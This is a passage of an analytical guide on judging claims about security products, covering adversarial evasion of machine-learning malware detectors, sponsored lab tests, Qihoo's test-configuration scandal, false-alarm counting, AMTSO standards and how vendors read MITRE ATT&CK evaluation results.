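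*DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) says that its detector surpassed the next best by "a relative margin of up to 217%" in this track. The table shows 77.7% against 35.8%, so the detector caught about 2.17 times as much malware, or 117% more, which is still a considerable improvement. A margin of 217% would require it to catch more than 100% of the malware.

DeepTrust's result is limited mostly by the rules of the test. Its developers knew that the organisers would change at most 100 features of each app, and they trained one of its models on examples with up to 100 changes. The result doesn't measure how DeepTrust would fare against someone who had studied it and faced no such limit. DeepTrust also raised 49 false alarms on the 5,000 harmless apps, just inside the permitted 1%, while Drebin raised 18, and it missed more than a fifth of the unaltered malware.

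Another track changed only the numerical description of each app. This is quicker to test, but nobody knows whether a working app could have the altered description. *Rapid degradation of linear Android Malware detection under white-box feature-space perturbations* (Irawan and Atmajaya, 2026) calls for the same caution. In its tests, the attacker had full knowledge of some simple detectors trained on data from about 100,000 apps, and the detectors' F1 scores fell by between 68% and 84%. This is good evidence that these models are fragile, but weaker evidence about what a malware writer could achieve.

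There is less published evidence for commercial products. After the 2020 contest, CUJO AI uploaded ten of the original files to VirusTotal, and on average 79% of the engines flagged them. For the winning team's altered versions, the average was 62%. The team had targeted the contest's three models, not these engines, so some of the effect carried over to products it hadn't studied. But ten files is a very small sample, and some engines flagged an altered file after passing the original.

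*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) tested altered malware from several generating programs against commercial engines on VirusTotal, which had 70 engines at the time. Of ten leading products, most resisted the malware well, but some were weaker. Some other engines were "highly vulnerable", and most of the generators evaded them fairly consistently. An average over all 70 would therefore describe few of them well, so a buyer needs the result for the specific product. VirusTotal scans also don't test whether a product can stop a malicious program once it runs.

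Whether robustness has improved depends on the detector. The best research defences seem to have improved, since the top entrants in the 2019 contest beat every model, while DeepTrust lost almost nothing in 2025. However, the contests differed in platform, attackers and rules, so their results can't be compared directly. Older designs are as fragile as they were. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems*, argue that a lack of thorough evaluation still limits what is known about adversarial defences. Nobody appears to have repeated the same test on commercial products over several years, so there is no earlier baseline for the good results that leading engines achieved in 2026.

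### Do other layers answer the result?

BlackBerry and Proofpoint replied that the researchers had beaten one component of a layered product. This is a reasonable defence of the product if the other layers would have stopped the attack. MRG Effitas found that traditional signatures still caught many of the files that had beaten the models in 2019. It concluded that combining methods makes evasion harder but still possible, and probably causes more false alarms. Skylight itself recommended combining machine learning with older techniques, as did the CERT Coordination Center.

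A second layer helps less if it fails on the same files as the first. If 85% of altered files get past a model and a behavioural layer catches 95% of those, about 4% get through both. But 34% get through if the behavioural layer catches only 60%. Kaya and colleagues found that the detection rate of behavioural models fell from 95% to 60% on the kind of file that earlier layers leave unresolved. They didn't test Cylance or deliberately altered files, but their result is a good reason not to multiply the advertised rates of separate layers.

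The order of the layers also matters. Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, told Vice that the product also used signatures and fixed rules, but that the AI took precedence. If the AI's verdict ends the inspection, a file that the model wrongly rates as harmless may never reach the later layers.

Researchers have a separate objection, which is more about advertising than protection. Skylight said it was testing the "silver bullet" perception of AI. A vendor that says its model makes older methods unnecessary cannot defend that claim by pointing to those methods. The researchers have the better argument here, because a bypass of the model undermines a claim about the model, whatever the rest of the product does. Refuting a claim that the whole product blocks 99% of attacks would take a test of the whole product with the settings customers use. Vendors are in the best position to run that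 test on the altered files and publish the result, but neither BlackBerry nor Proofpoint included such a test in its response.

### What real attackers use

Vendors can also object that criminals rarely use the techniques in academic papers, many of which rely on algorithms that learn how to alter a file. The competitions offer some support for this objection. Quiring and colleagues observed that the attacks in 2020 relied on human expertise rather than learning algorithms. Half of the 2021 entrants who answered a survey had a background in information security, compared with 38% in machine learning. Because contestants aren't criminals, this is only indirect evidence of what criminals do.

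Even if the objection is right, it gives a buyer only limited reassurance. Attackers may ignore elaborate techniques because easier ones work. Skylight's researchers said they were not AI experts, and they needed about a week for the analysis, the bypass and the article. The CERT Coordination Center thought unsophisticated attackers could use the result.

The objection justifies giving less weight to a test that assumes full knowledge of the model and changes only the numbers fed into it. A test that uses working files, easy alterations and an ordinary copy of the product is harder to dismiss. If a vendor says its detector resists evasion, the buyer can ask for an outside tester's results from this second kind of test, including the number of attempts allowed per file and a retest after the latest fix.

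## Reading a test laboratory's report

Test laboratories routinely run the whole-product tests missing from BlackBerry's and Proofpoint's replies, although mostly with ordinary malware. Their reports are the best public evidence on most commercial products. But a headline score depends on the choice of competing products, samples, settings and scoring method, so the reader has to check those choices first.

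### Who paid and who chose the rivals

Bitdefender, a Romanian security company, commissioned AV-Comparatives' *Advanced Endpoint Protection Test* (2018), which compared nine business products between November 2017 and January 2018. Bitdefender also chose the eight rivals. It came first, or tied for first, in all three tests for which the laboratory published percentages:

| Product | Settings | New malware, offline | Web and email attacks | Ransomware |
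|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | all features on | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Cylance | default | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Kaspersky | default | 97.5% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| CrowdStrike | maximum | 97.1% | 97.1% | 95.7% |
| Symantec | default | 95.5% | 99.7% | 97.3% |
| Sophos | two extra features on | 89.0% | 100% | 95.3% |
| McAfee | default | 84.8% | 95.2% | 97.0% |
| Carbon Black | default | 83.3% | 91.9% | 86.3% |
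| SentinelOne | maximum | 81.0% | 84.2% | 76.3% |

There is no sign that anyone falsified these results. A sponsor can get a favourable comparison honestly, by leaving out strong rivals and asking for the kind of test that suits its product. Microsoft, ESET and Trend Micro were not among the eight, so a buyer can't use Bitdefender's first place to judge how it compares with them. Bitdefender also asked for the offline test, a type that AV-Comparatives used to run in its public series.

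AV-Comparatives bought the eight rival products from distributors, as a customer would, but Bitdefender, the sponsor, supplied its own. Bitdefender's first build had a bug in its sandbox driver, and AV-Comparatives corrected the results after a fix. That may have been reasonable if customers received the same fix, but a customer who had installed the first build would have had the protection shown in the uncorrected results. The laboratory mentions no similar correction for a rival.

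SentinelOne came last in the test with version 1.8.4, the newest that existing customers could get from their console in November. New customers had been getting version 2.0 since September, so the result was relevant to many existing customers but less so to anyone deciding whether to buy.

Readers can still learn a good deal from the table in this commissioned test, because AV-Comparatives disclosed the sponsor, the choice of rivals, the versions and the bug. The results for the other eight products are probably more trustworthy than Bitdefender's, because Bitdefender had little reason to care whether Kaspersky beat McAfee.

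### Settings and internet access

AV-Comparatives switched on every feature of Bitdefender's product and set CrowdStrike's and SentinelOne's to maximum. In Sophos's product it activated a deep-learning detector and a function that suppresses false alarms. It left the other five at their defaults, saying that such products either already had high protection by default or did not allow changes to the relevant settings. It did not say which reason applied to which product.

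Unequal settings can't explain much of the ranking. SentinelOne came last in all three tests even though it ran at maximum settings, while Cylance came second in two of them at its defaults. Settings may still have affected particular comparisons. McAfee or Carbon Black might have blocked more with a stricter configuration, if one was available, but would probably have raised more false alarms.

Internet access seems to have mattered more for some products than for others. In the offline test, the laboratory froze each product's malware definitions on 14 November 2017 and used 1,000 samples that first appeared in the following week. No product could use updates or its vendor's cloud service. This is a good test of a claim that a model recognises malware it has never seen. The web and email test is closer to normal use for an office computer that is always online, and Sophos rose from sixth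 place offline to joint first in that test. The two tests used different malware, so the rise of 11 percentage points does not measure the effect of the connection alone.

When laboratories test corporate products, they now often let the vendor choose the settings. In AV-Comparatives' *Endpoint Prevention and Response (EPR) Test 2025* (2025), engineers from each vendor helped set up their own product, and the laboratory published the changes. CrowdStrike had everything enabled and set to "Extra Aggressive". ESET's product held back unknown programs for up to five minutes while the vendor's cloud service analysed them. Elastic changed a single setting. AV-Comparatives defends this practice by saying that large companies normally configure such products with the vendor's help. A smaller firm that installs the product and keeps the default settings should not expect the same results.

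### Qihoo 360 and Tencent

A published list of settings helps only if it describes both the product that the laboratory received and the one that customers use. In 2015, three laboratories (AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin) found that Qihoo 360, a large Chinese vendor, had submitted products for testing that were set up differently from the ones its customers used.

The Register's *CHEATER! Test labs out AV vendor for using rival's engine* reports that Qihoo's product contained its own detection engine and one licensed from Bitdefender. Qihoo submitted versions for testing with Bitdefender's engine on and its own off, but the default for its main users, in China, was the reverse. The testing laboratories said in a joint statement that their data indicated the users' configuration would give considerably less protection and probably more false alarms. They withdrew the certifications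 Qihoo had received in 2015.

Qihoo denied cheating and blamed the demands of the tests. The laboratories did acknowledge that users could change the engine settings themselves, so the tested configuration was available to them. But most users never change their settings, which is why most tests require the defaults. The awards therefore went to a configuration that few of Qihoo's users had, and they largely reflected the quality of a rival's engine.

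Qihoo in turn accused two Chinese competitors, Baidu and Tencent, of including flags in their products that named test laboratories. A flag is a marker in a program's code that the program can check to determine its next step, so a vendor could in principle use one to make its product behave differently during a test. The laboratories rejected the complaint. The Register reported that they considered the flags legitimate and thought the flags could even put the products at a disadvantage.

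Tencent soon lost its awards as well, but for another reason. The laboratories concluded that its products contained optimisations that improved their speed ratings in tests but did little for ordinary users and might weaken protection. Tencent was back in AV-Comparatives' tests by March 2017.

Bitdefender's 2018 test and the 2025 enterprise test also used settings that many customers would not have had, but AV-Comparatives disclosed them, so readers could discount the score or copy the configuration. Qihoo's configuration misled readers because nobody had told them about it. A laboratory can reduce this risk by buying the product anonymously or downloading it as a customer would. This is harder with corporate products, which often need an account and help from the vendor.

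### The false-alarm test

AV-Comparatives' 2018 test shows why a protection score needs a false-alarm result from the same configuration. The test included 25 attacks, most of which used PowerShell, a scripting tool built into Windows. Cylance's product stopped 24 of them, mainly because its default policy blocked all scripts. When the laboratory ran 25 harmless scripts from Microsoft, only Cylance's product blocked all of them. AV-Comparatives left the 24 out of its table because the product had not distinguished between malicious and harmless scripts. Such a policy might suit a company that never uses scripts, but the score would not be evidence of good detection.

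Products with similar protection scores can differ widely in how many false alarms they raise. AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test March 2017* (2017) covered 21 products. ESET and Microsoft had no false alarms, and the median was three. Avast and AVG had 20 each, Trend Micro 29, Symantec 96 and CrowdStrike 125.

These counts depend on rules that a reader has to know:

- Several false alarms on parts of the same application count as one.
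- Cracked software and similar questionable tools do not count, and neither do files that apparently nobody uses.
- The laboratory lowers a product's score only if it has more than ten false alarms.

Sixteen of the 21 products had fewer than ten false alarms, so false alarms did not lower their awards. The final award therefore did not distinguish a product with nine from one with none, although the product with nine would have caused more work for its users.

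AV-Comparatives points out that no complete collection of legitimate files exists, so false-alarm counts are useful only for comparing products. The difference between 125 and two is far too large to be an accident of the sample, but a difference between three and four means almost nothing. A reader also cannot calculate a false-alarm rate from a count without knowing how many harmless files were in the set.

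The laboratory also gave some reasons not to judge the worst results too harshly. CrowdStrike was new to the test and Symantec had just returned, and the laboratory expected both to do much better next time. CrowdStrike's product was meant for companies, and several of the files it flagged belonged to games, which many employers would not allow anyway. That is a fair point for those employers, but a buyer can apply it only by checking the list of flagged files, usually in the report's appendix. Symantec asked AV-Comparatives to remove the names its product had given to the files it flagged, and the laboratory agreed.

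False alarms on very popular programs rarely show up in such tests, because vendors usually notice and fix them quickly. But a single false alarm that blocks a program everyone in a company needs can be more damaging than a hundred on obscure files. The laboratory's count therefore measures how prone a product is to false alarms, but is a poor guide to the worst damage they could cause.

### How vendors dispute samples

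After a test, vendors may object that a file they missed was not malicious. If many objections succeed, the laboratory might have chosen its samples badly or given in too easily to its customers. AV-Comparatives' *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test* describes one round of objections in enough detail to judge whether either happened.

The test used about 38,000 samples, and 21 vendors took part. Nine of them gave feedback. They disputed 38 samples in total, and the laboratory accepted 25 of the objections. It had removed some other samples before any vendor complained. According to AV-Comparatives, none of the disputed files was corrupted or clearly harmless, and all did something suspicious. The disagreement was over whether they were malware or merely risky software. The accepted objections changed no ranking or award.

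Two-thirds is a high acceptance rate, but it applies to the most doubtful files in the set. The 25 files made up less than 0.1% of the samples, so even if a single vendor had missed them all, removing them would have raised its score by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In a test of 50 attacks, one successful objection raises a vendor's score by two percentage points. Buyers should look more closely at disputes when the test is small.

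The procedure also tends to bias scores upward. Vendors review the samples they missed, so they have a reason to report harmless files that the laboratory wrongly counted as malware, but they have no reason to report such files if their product flagged them. The laboratory's own checks can offset this bias, and AV-Comparatives says it checks its samples throughout the feedback period. It also says that vendors sometimes dispute plainly malicious files, and that it rejects these objections after investigating them.

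The twelve vendors that raised no objection may not have agreed with the labels, because many products use an engine licensed from another company, and their vendors may leave disputes to that company. AV-Comparatives makes the final decision and admits that some people may consider its decisions imperfect. It also published the hashes of 20 files from past disputes and invited the public to comment on them through VirusTotal. Outsiders could therefore see what the borderline cases were like, but 20 files chosen by the laboratory can't show how well it decides in general.

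A laboratory's choice of samples probably affects the scores more than any dispute. AV-Comparatives says it concentrates on current, relevant malware and leaves out exotic samples, so readers should expect high protection rates. A buyer who sees a 99% score in such a test learns that the product handles common malware, as most of its competitors do.

### From scores to awards

In its 2025 enterprise test, which it used for certification, AV-Comparatives ran 50 attacks against each of 12 products. Each attack had up to three phases: gaining a foothold on one computer, spreading through the internal network, and stealing or damaging data. An attack moved to the next phase only if the product had not blocked it. The scenarios drew on ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods kept by the US non-profit MITRE, which also evaluates security products.

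AV-Comparatives calculated what share of the attacks each product had blocked by the end of each phase and averaged the three shares. One product, whose vendor chose to stay anonymous, had blocked 74% by the end of the first phase, 94% by the end of the second and 100% by the end of the third. Its score for blocking was therefore

(74 + 94 + 100) / 3 = 89.3%.

The laboratory used the same method to calculate a second score, for reporting attacks to the customer's staff, and averaged the two. Ten products met the certification requirements, which were an average of at least 92% and an acceptable estimate of the product's total cost.

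Under this formula, a product could let 12 of the 50 attacks get past the first phase and still reach 92%, as long as it blocked and reported all 12 in the second. That isn't necessarily too lenient, since stopping an intruder before any data are lost is valuable. But products from Bitdefender, G Data and Kaspersky all received the same certificate, even though Bitdefender's blocked all 50 attacks in the first phase and the other two each let seven through to the second.

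The raw totals are even less informative. All 12 products eventually blocked all 50 attacks, including the two products that failed. Each of those two let three attacks reach the final phase. AV-Comparatives estimates that an attack blocked and reported in that phase costs 75% as much as a full breach, yet either vendor could have advertised "100% prevention". Bitdefender (2026) described its result in the following year's test as "100% Prevention and Near-Perfect Detection Rates". It could have made a stronger claim in 2025, when its product stopped every attack in the first phase. A buyer should ask any vendor that quotes 100% in which phase its product stopped the attacks.

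The cost estimate depends heavily on assumptions. If a product blocked one harmless action in the test, AV-Comparatives added $1.76 million to its cost, or $352 for each of 5,000 computers. Elastic's product cost $167 per computer over five years, so a single false alarm more than tripled its cost. A second would have brought the added cost to $1,760 per computer. The $1.76 million comes from a 2015 estimate of what companies waste each year on inaccurate security information, adjusted for inflation. Penalising false alarms is sensible, but one or two events in a short test cannot support such precise costs.

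AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) announced in September that 11 of 14 products had passed the new edition. DoNews' *AV-Comparatives 2026企业防护测试揭晓* (2026), an automatically generated news summary, reports that the test again used 50 attacks, some built with the help of AI, and kept the pass mark at 92%. The pass rate was 79%, compared with 83% the year before. With so few products and a different set of entrants, this small fall doesn't show whether the test had become harder.

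A buyer who picked one of the 14 products at random would have had a 79% chance of choosing a certified one. The award rules out only a few poor choices, which makes it useful as a minimum requirement, and a high pass rate is no fault if most of the products are good. But the award cannot help the buyer choose among the 11 winners, although vendors advertise it as if it set them apart. AV-Comparatives' ordinary test series for business products is even less selective. *Independent testing shows which business security products actually hold up* (2026) reports that 15 of 16 products won that series' award.

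The list of winners also doesn't show which other products were tested. In the 2025 test, vendors whose products failed could remain anonymous, and both did. If a well-known product is missing from such a list, a buyer can't tell whether it failed or never entered. When AV-Comparatives (2026) announced the results of a separate attack detection test in May, it likewise named only the nine certified products. Anonymity probably persuades more vendors to take part, and the laboratory does publish the scores of anonymous products in the enterprise test. But it doesn't identify the products that failed, which is what their customers would find most useful to know.

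The certificate is therefore most useful as a reason to read the full report. A buyer can use the report to compare how many attacks each product stopped in the first phase and how often it blocked harmless work, and to judge whether its settings would be practical in their own company. Differences of one or two attacks out of 50 should carry little weight. For example, the second anonymous product missed the 92% mark by 0.3 points, which is about what it would have gained by blocking one more attack a phase earlier.

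### What AMTSO's standard requires

Many of the questions so far concern information that a laboratory could disclose before a test begins, and AMTSO drew up its standard to get such information disclosed. Jacob (2017) reported in *AMTSO Membership Approves Major Step Forward in Testing Standards* that "several recent controversies in published tests" had shown the need for a standard. An early draft, *Testing Protocol Standards for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (AMTSO, 2017), set out what testers and vendors had to tell each other, and how, in both public and private tests. Testers were using version 1.3 in August 2026.

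Under the standard, a tester must announce a public test in advance and publish a plan for it. AMTSO's *Test Plan Template and Usage Directions* (2020) gives testers a structure for a compliant plan. In the plan, the tester promises to treat all products fairly and equally, and to disclose how the test is funded and any material conflict of interest. Vendors can then comment in two phases, before and after the results are available. AMTSO checks whether the tester followed these rules and publishes a compliance report.

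A vendor that is a "participant" makes formal statements, which AMTSO calls attestations, in return for guaranteed rights. A vendor that is merely "included" does not have to make them, but the laboratory can still test its product.

AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) records how this worked in one test. MRG Effitas issued its notice on 20 May 2026 and began testing on 26 May, so vendors had six days to object to the plan before testing started. Two of the eight vendors, Avast and Avira, became participants. The other six, including Microsoft and Bitdefender, were included in the test without becoming participants. The first comment phase ran from the notice until the results were published on 24 August, and the second ran from then until 1 September. A vendor's objections to the results could therefore appear after publication, and a reader who looked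 only on the first day would have missed them.

AMTSO confirmed that the test complied with the standard. This is good evidence that the laboratory gave notice, published its plan and let vendors comment. It doesn't show that the samples resembled what customers face or that the scoring was sensible, because the standard mainly regulates disclosure and procedure. A test with easy samples could comply if the tester had described it properly. AMTSO is also not a neutral outsider, since its members include the companies under test. NSS Labs, an American test laboratory, sued AMTSO and several vendors over the standard in 2018.

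AMTSO's *Documents* also lists guidelines, adopted on 2 September 2026, for testing "agentic" security products, in which AI systems carry out tasks on their own. On the same day, AMTSO extended its sandbox evaluation framework to cases where the sample being examined is a language model. These documents are guidance, so a tester can follow the standard without adopting them.

### Cylance and the laboratories

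Cylance's dispute with the testing industry in 2016 and 2017 involved most of these issues. The company stayed out of most public comparative tests. It argued that these tests favoured its older rivals because they used malware already in circulation, for which those vendors had had time to write signatures. In Cylance's view, a product built to recognise unknown malware would get little credit for doing so.

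Sophos objected to the comparisons that Cylance offered instead, complaining that Cylance had run Sophos's product with some of its protection turned off, which would make any side-by-side demonstration meaningless. The dispute later extended to the samples that vendors give prospective customers, including 48 files that Cylance gave one buyer.

AV-TEST then produced a study, commissioned by Cylance, in which Cylance's product stopped over 97% of the threats while five rivals averaged 42%. The sponsor of such a test usually has some influence over the kinds of sample used, and a gap this wide suggests that these samples were of a kind the rivals handled particularly badly.

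Cylance had a reasonable case for commissioning its own test. If the standard tests did not measure what was new about its product, someone had to design one that did, and an established laboratory was a better choice than Cylance's own staff. Its rivals argued that a vendor that avoids public tests and then publishes one it paid for shows buyers only a favourable result. Both arguments are sound, and the remedy for both is a test of unknown malware that Cylance did not pay for.

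The test Bitdefender commissioned came close to that. Bitdefender, a competitor of Cylance, had no reason to make Cylance's product look good, and AV-Comparatives bought the product from a distributor. In the offline test on new malware, Cylance's product stopped 99.5% of the samples, missing five out of 1,000. Products from four established vendors (Kaspersky, Symantec, Sophos and McAfee) stopped an average of 91.7%, missing about 83 out of 1,000.

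Cylance was therefore right that its model was unusually good at recognising new malware, and the 97% looks believable. The 42% is not an accurate general description of competing products. The two studies were about a year apart and used different malware, and Sophos had added a deep-learning detector in the meantime, so some of the difference may be real improvement. But established products are unlikely to have gone from missing more than half of new threats to missing a twelfth within a year. More likely, the AV-TEST study measured a narrower kind of threat than its headline figures implied.

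The test that supported Cylance's detection claim also measured false alarms. In the web and email test, Cylance's product raised 12 false alarms on 300 harmless items, four times as many as Sophos's product, which had stopped every attack.

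## Reading the results of simulated attacks

MITRE, which keeps the ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' methods, also tests security products each year in its Enterprise Evaluations. Its staff replay the known steps of a real attacker group against each product in a controlled network, then publish what the product reported at each step. MITRE doesn't give an overall score or name a winner. Vendors calculate their own scores from the published data, and several can reach "100%" in the same round by counting different things.

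### How MITRE runs an evaluation

As Trifiletti explains in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, several teams prepare each round. Analysts choose an attacker group and study its malware and methods. Developers build similar tools and use them to break into a simulated company. Other specialists work out what a product should detect and how to limit false alarms. Vendors enter voluntarily, so they can prepare for the test.

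MITRE divides each attack into steps and each step into substeps, which are single actions such as running a command or copying a file. In the 2022 round, it sorted each product's response to a substep into one of five categories:

- None: the product had no record of the action.
- Telemetry: it recorded the action but did not call it malicious.
- General: it flagged the action as malicious without explaining why.
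- Tactic: it also gave the attacker's aim, such as stealing passwords.
- Technique: it also identified the method.

MITRE separately marked alerts that came late and alerts that appeared only after the vendor had changed the product's settings.

*Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, by the research firm Forrester, describes the order of the 2024 tests. The detection tests came first. In these, MITRE lets the attack run to the end so that every substep takes place. Each vendor then had a day to change settings, add detection rules or collect more data before a retest. The protection tests, in which products may block the attack, came last.

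### What "all 20 steps" can mean

*Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed about 16,400 detections from the evaluation's first four rounds. One of its examples is CrowdStrike's claim of 100% coverage in the 2020 round, which imitated the criminal groups Carbanak and FIN7. CrowdStrike counted 20 steps, which consisted of 174 substeps. Its product did not record 22 of those substeps, and it raised no alarm for 88 of the 152 it did record.

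| What counts as detected | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steps, as CrowdStrike counted them | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| Substeps the product recorded | 152 of 174 | 87% |
| Substeps it flagged as malicious | 64 of 174 | 37% |

The last figure is slightly uncertain because Shen and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that the product flagged 46.2% of the substeps it recorded, which would be about 70, not 64.

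Shen and colleagues conclude that the claim does not match the results. The claim could be literally true if a step counts as covered once the product has recorded any of its substeps, which is probably how CrowdStrike counted. By that rule, a vendor could claim 100% coverage after recording only 20 of the 174 substeps, or 11%.

One alarm can expose a whole attack, so the 37% is also not the share of attacks that the product would catch. Many substeps are also ordinary actions. Forrester's example is opening a Unix shell, a window for typing commands, which an attacker might do but many employees do every day. A product that raised an alarm each time would score well on that substep but be a nuisance in practice.

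Shen and colleagues propose a "confidence" score that rewards detail. It gives each recorded substep one point for telemetry, two for a general alert, three for a tactic and four for a technique, then divides the total by the maximum possible for those substeps. A product that recorded telemetry for every substep but raised no alerts would score 25%. The score ignores substeps with no record, so a product that recorded only one substep but identified its technique would score 100%. The score therefore needs to be read alongside the share of substeps the product recorded.

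Vendors also advertise coverage of ATT&CK techniques, an even weaker measure. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues found 12 vendors that advertised their evaluation results. They also examined the detection rules of three commercial products, which covered 48% to 55% of the catalogue's 191 techniques. Without the rules for low and medium risks, coverage fell to about 25%. Some of the gaps are reasonable, since some techniques take place outside the customer's computers and detecting others would cause too many false alarms.

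A product that covers a technique also doesn't necessarily detect every form of it. In the 2020 round, every product recorded the technique in which an attacker packages stolen data before sending it out, but in 2022 only one of 30 did. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to the many ways an attacker can carry out the same technique.

### False alarms in the 2024 round

For several years, MITRE's results did not include a count of false alarms, which Shen and colleagues called an important gap. A vendor could configure its product to flag nearly everything without hurting its results. According to Forrester, some products issued thousands of alerts in a single scenario.

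MITRE added tests for false alarms in 2024, in a round that imitated two kinds of ransomware and North Korean malware for Apple computers. Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* (2024) reports that the detection phase included 20 harmless activities and the protection phase included 30. MITRE also began to publish the number of alerts. Palo Alto Networks' *The Essential Guide to the 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* reports that MITRE dropped the telemetry category, so merely recording an action no longer counted as a detection.

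William Booth, who ran the MITRE ATT&CK evaluations, said in CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors* that some vendors "had higher false-positive rates than detection rates". Their products were more likely to flag a harmless activity in the test than a malicious one, so an alarm from one of them would be slight evidence that the activity was harmless.

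Booth also described vendors with "100% detections" and a false-alarm rate of 90%. In the detection phase, that would mean flagging 18 of the 20 harmless activities. Such a product would still have a precision of 82% (80 of 98 alarms), but only because the round's 80 malicious substeps outnumbered the harmless activities by four to one. The sample of harmless activities is also so small that each false alarm adds five percentage points to the rate.

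Some advertising included the new figures. N-able's *MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK evaluation* promotes SentinelOne's product, which N-able builds into its own, by citing 100% detection, no delays and 88% fewer alerts than the median vendor. This is more informative than a detection rate alone. Cynet's *Beware misleading claims about the 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* accuses other vendors of leaving out smaller competitors that had beaten them and of comparing themselves with companies that had not entered. Cynet took part itself and has an obvious interest, but MITRE's data are public, so anyone can check a particular comparison.

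### Three perfect scores from 2025

The 2025 round was the first to include attacks on cloud services. MITRE (2025) modelled one scenario on Scattered Spider, a criminal group known for deceiving people to get into their employers' systems, and the other on Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group. MITRE also gave more weight to blocking attacks and to alerts precise enough for staff to act on. Eleven vendors took part, and several advertised 100% results.

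Three of the announcements show how different these results were. CrowdStrike (2025) claimed 100% detection, 100% protection and no false alarms. Cybereason claimed 100% detection and no false alarms without changing any settings. Sophos claimed 100% detection and noted in a footnote that the figure came from the "Configuration Change" run. The last two rows of the table come from Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*.

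| | CrowdStrike | Cybereason | Sophos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substeps detected | 100% | 90 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| When counted | after all runs | with original settings | after a change of settings |
| Method identified | 100% | 100% of "meaningful" substeps | 86 of 90 |
| Blocked harmless activity | no | yes | yes |
| Alerts in each scenario | a handful | a handful | hundreds |

By the time of a retest, a vendor has watched the attack and knows which substeps its product missed. If it then writes rules for those substeps, the retest resembles a malware test whose files were in the training data. A good result still shows that the product collects the necessary information and that the vendor's engineers can use it quickly, but not how the product would have handled the attack the first time, which is what most customers need to know. CrowdStrike's chart also can't show whether Falcon detected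 everything at the first attempt, because its caption dates the figures to "after all execution runs were completed".

Cybereason's detection claim is the strongest of the three because it is based on the original settings. Its claim about false alarms is doubtful. One protection test consisted entirely of harmless activity, and Forrester reports that products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos each blocked some of it. Cybereason claimed perfect scores "in detection and protection with no false positives", so it does not appear to have been counting only the detection tests. Later in the same announcement, it described its false alarms as "minimal" and "extremely low", which fits Forrester's account better.

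The "100% protection" rests on only five attacks. MITRE planned seven tests, but one was the harmless one, and MITRE dropped another because it was hard to tell the attacker's changes to a login system from an administrator's legitimate work. By the formula used earlier for perfect scores, stopping all five attacks is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 45%.

A buyer also has to check which products each vendor entered. In earlier rounds, most vendors entered a single endpoint product. In 2025, Trend Micro combined modules for endpoints, networks and cloud services, and Cyberani entered a managed service that included several tools. A customer who buys only the endpoint module should not expect the advertised result.

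Forrester explains that the products with a handful of alerts grouped related events into one case, so they did not necessarily detect less than the products with hundreds. Many of Sophos's alerts had low or medium priority, and its console may hide some of them. The number of alerts therefore measures how much sorting the product leaves to the customer's staff, not how many alerts are false.

### From single steps to whole attacks

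Some substeps matter far more than others, but counting them treats them all as equally important. In one attack from the 2022 round, a Windows program loaded a malicious file that then carried out much of the rest of the attack. A product that missed this substep would struggle to connect the earlier steps with the later ones. Missing another substep, in which Microsoft Word loaded a file, would have done little harm. Shen and colleagues therefore mapped which actions led to which, and found that 25 of the 30 products had recorded enough to follow the attack on every computer the product could monitor.

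Products that recorded an attack did not always stop it. In the nine protection tests of that round, which 22 vendors entered, the published counts imply that products blocked the attack in 152 of 193 attempts, or 79%. The rate ranged from 95% in the two easiest tests to 53% in the only test on Linux. Some products recorded a clearly malicious sequence but blocked it only several steps later, or never.

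The design of the tests also affected the results. Four of the protection tests used parts of an attack that had run as one continuous sequence in the detection phase. In three of these four, the share of products that blocked the attack was clearly lower than in the earlier tests. The lowest rate, 55%, came from a test with only two actions, copying the contents of a disk and copying the Windows settings database, both of which an administrator might do. A product that classifies an action by the events before it has little information in such a test, so its score may understate how well it would do against the whole attack.

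MITRE had a good reason to use short sequences, and it used them again in 2024. If a product blocks the first action of a long attack, testers can't see how it would have handled the rest. A buyer can use the results of whole attacks to judge whether the customer would have been harmed, and the results of short sequences to find where the product is weak.

Shen and colleagues also found signs of improvement. Products flagged an average of 69.8% of the actions they recorded in the 2020 round and 85.5% in 2022, calculated technique by technique. Vendors probably improved, but the two rounds used different attacks, so the figures can't show by how much. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, has warned against using the evaluations to measure progress over time.

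### Why large vendors left

About 30 vendors took part in MITRE's evaluations in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks all took part in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), Microsoft announced in June that it would concentrate on its internal security programme and on new products. In September, SentinelOne said it wanted its engineers to work on projects for customers, and Palo Alto Networks said it wanted to speed up development.

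Clancy agreed that taking part requires a lot of staff time, but thought there were other reasons. He said MITRE tries to make each round harder than the last, and "sometimes, we don't get the balance quite right". MITRE had also stopped holding a yearly forum where vendors helped to set the test's objectives. A product manager at ManageEngine, a vendor that planned to enter in 2026, pointed to the new alert counts and the untried cloud attacks. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, said the evaluations had become "vendor theater", in which companies spent heavily on publicity instead of security. CrowdStrike still took part that year and advertised its perfect score.

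None of this shows why the three vendors left. Their explanation is plausible, but a vendor that expected a bad result would have had good reason to give the same one.

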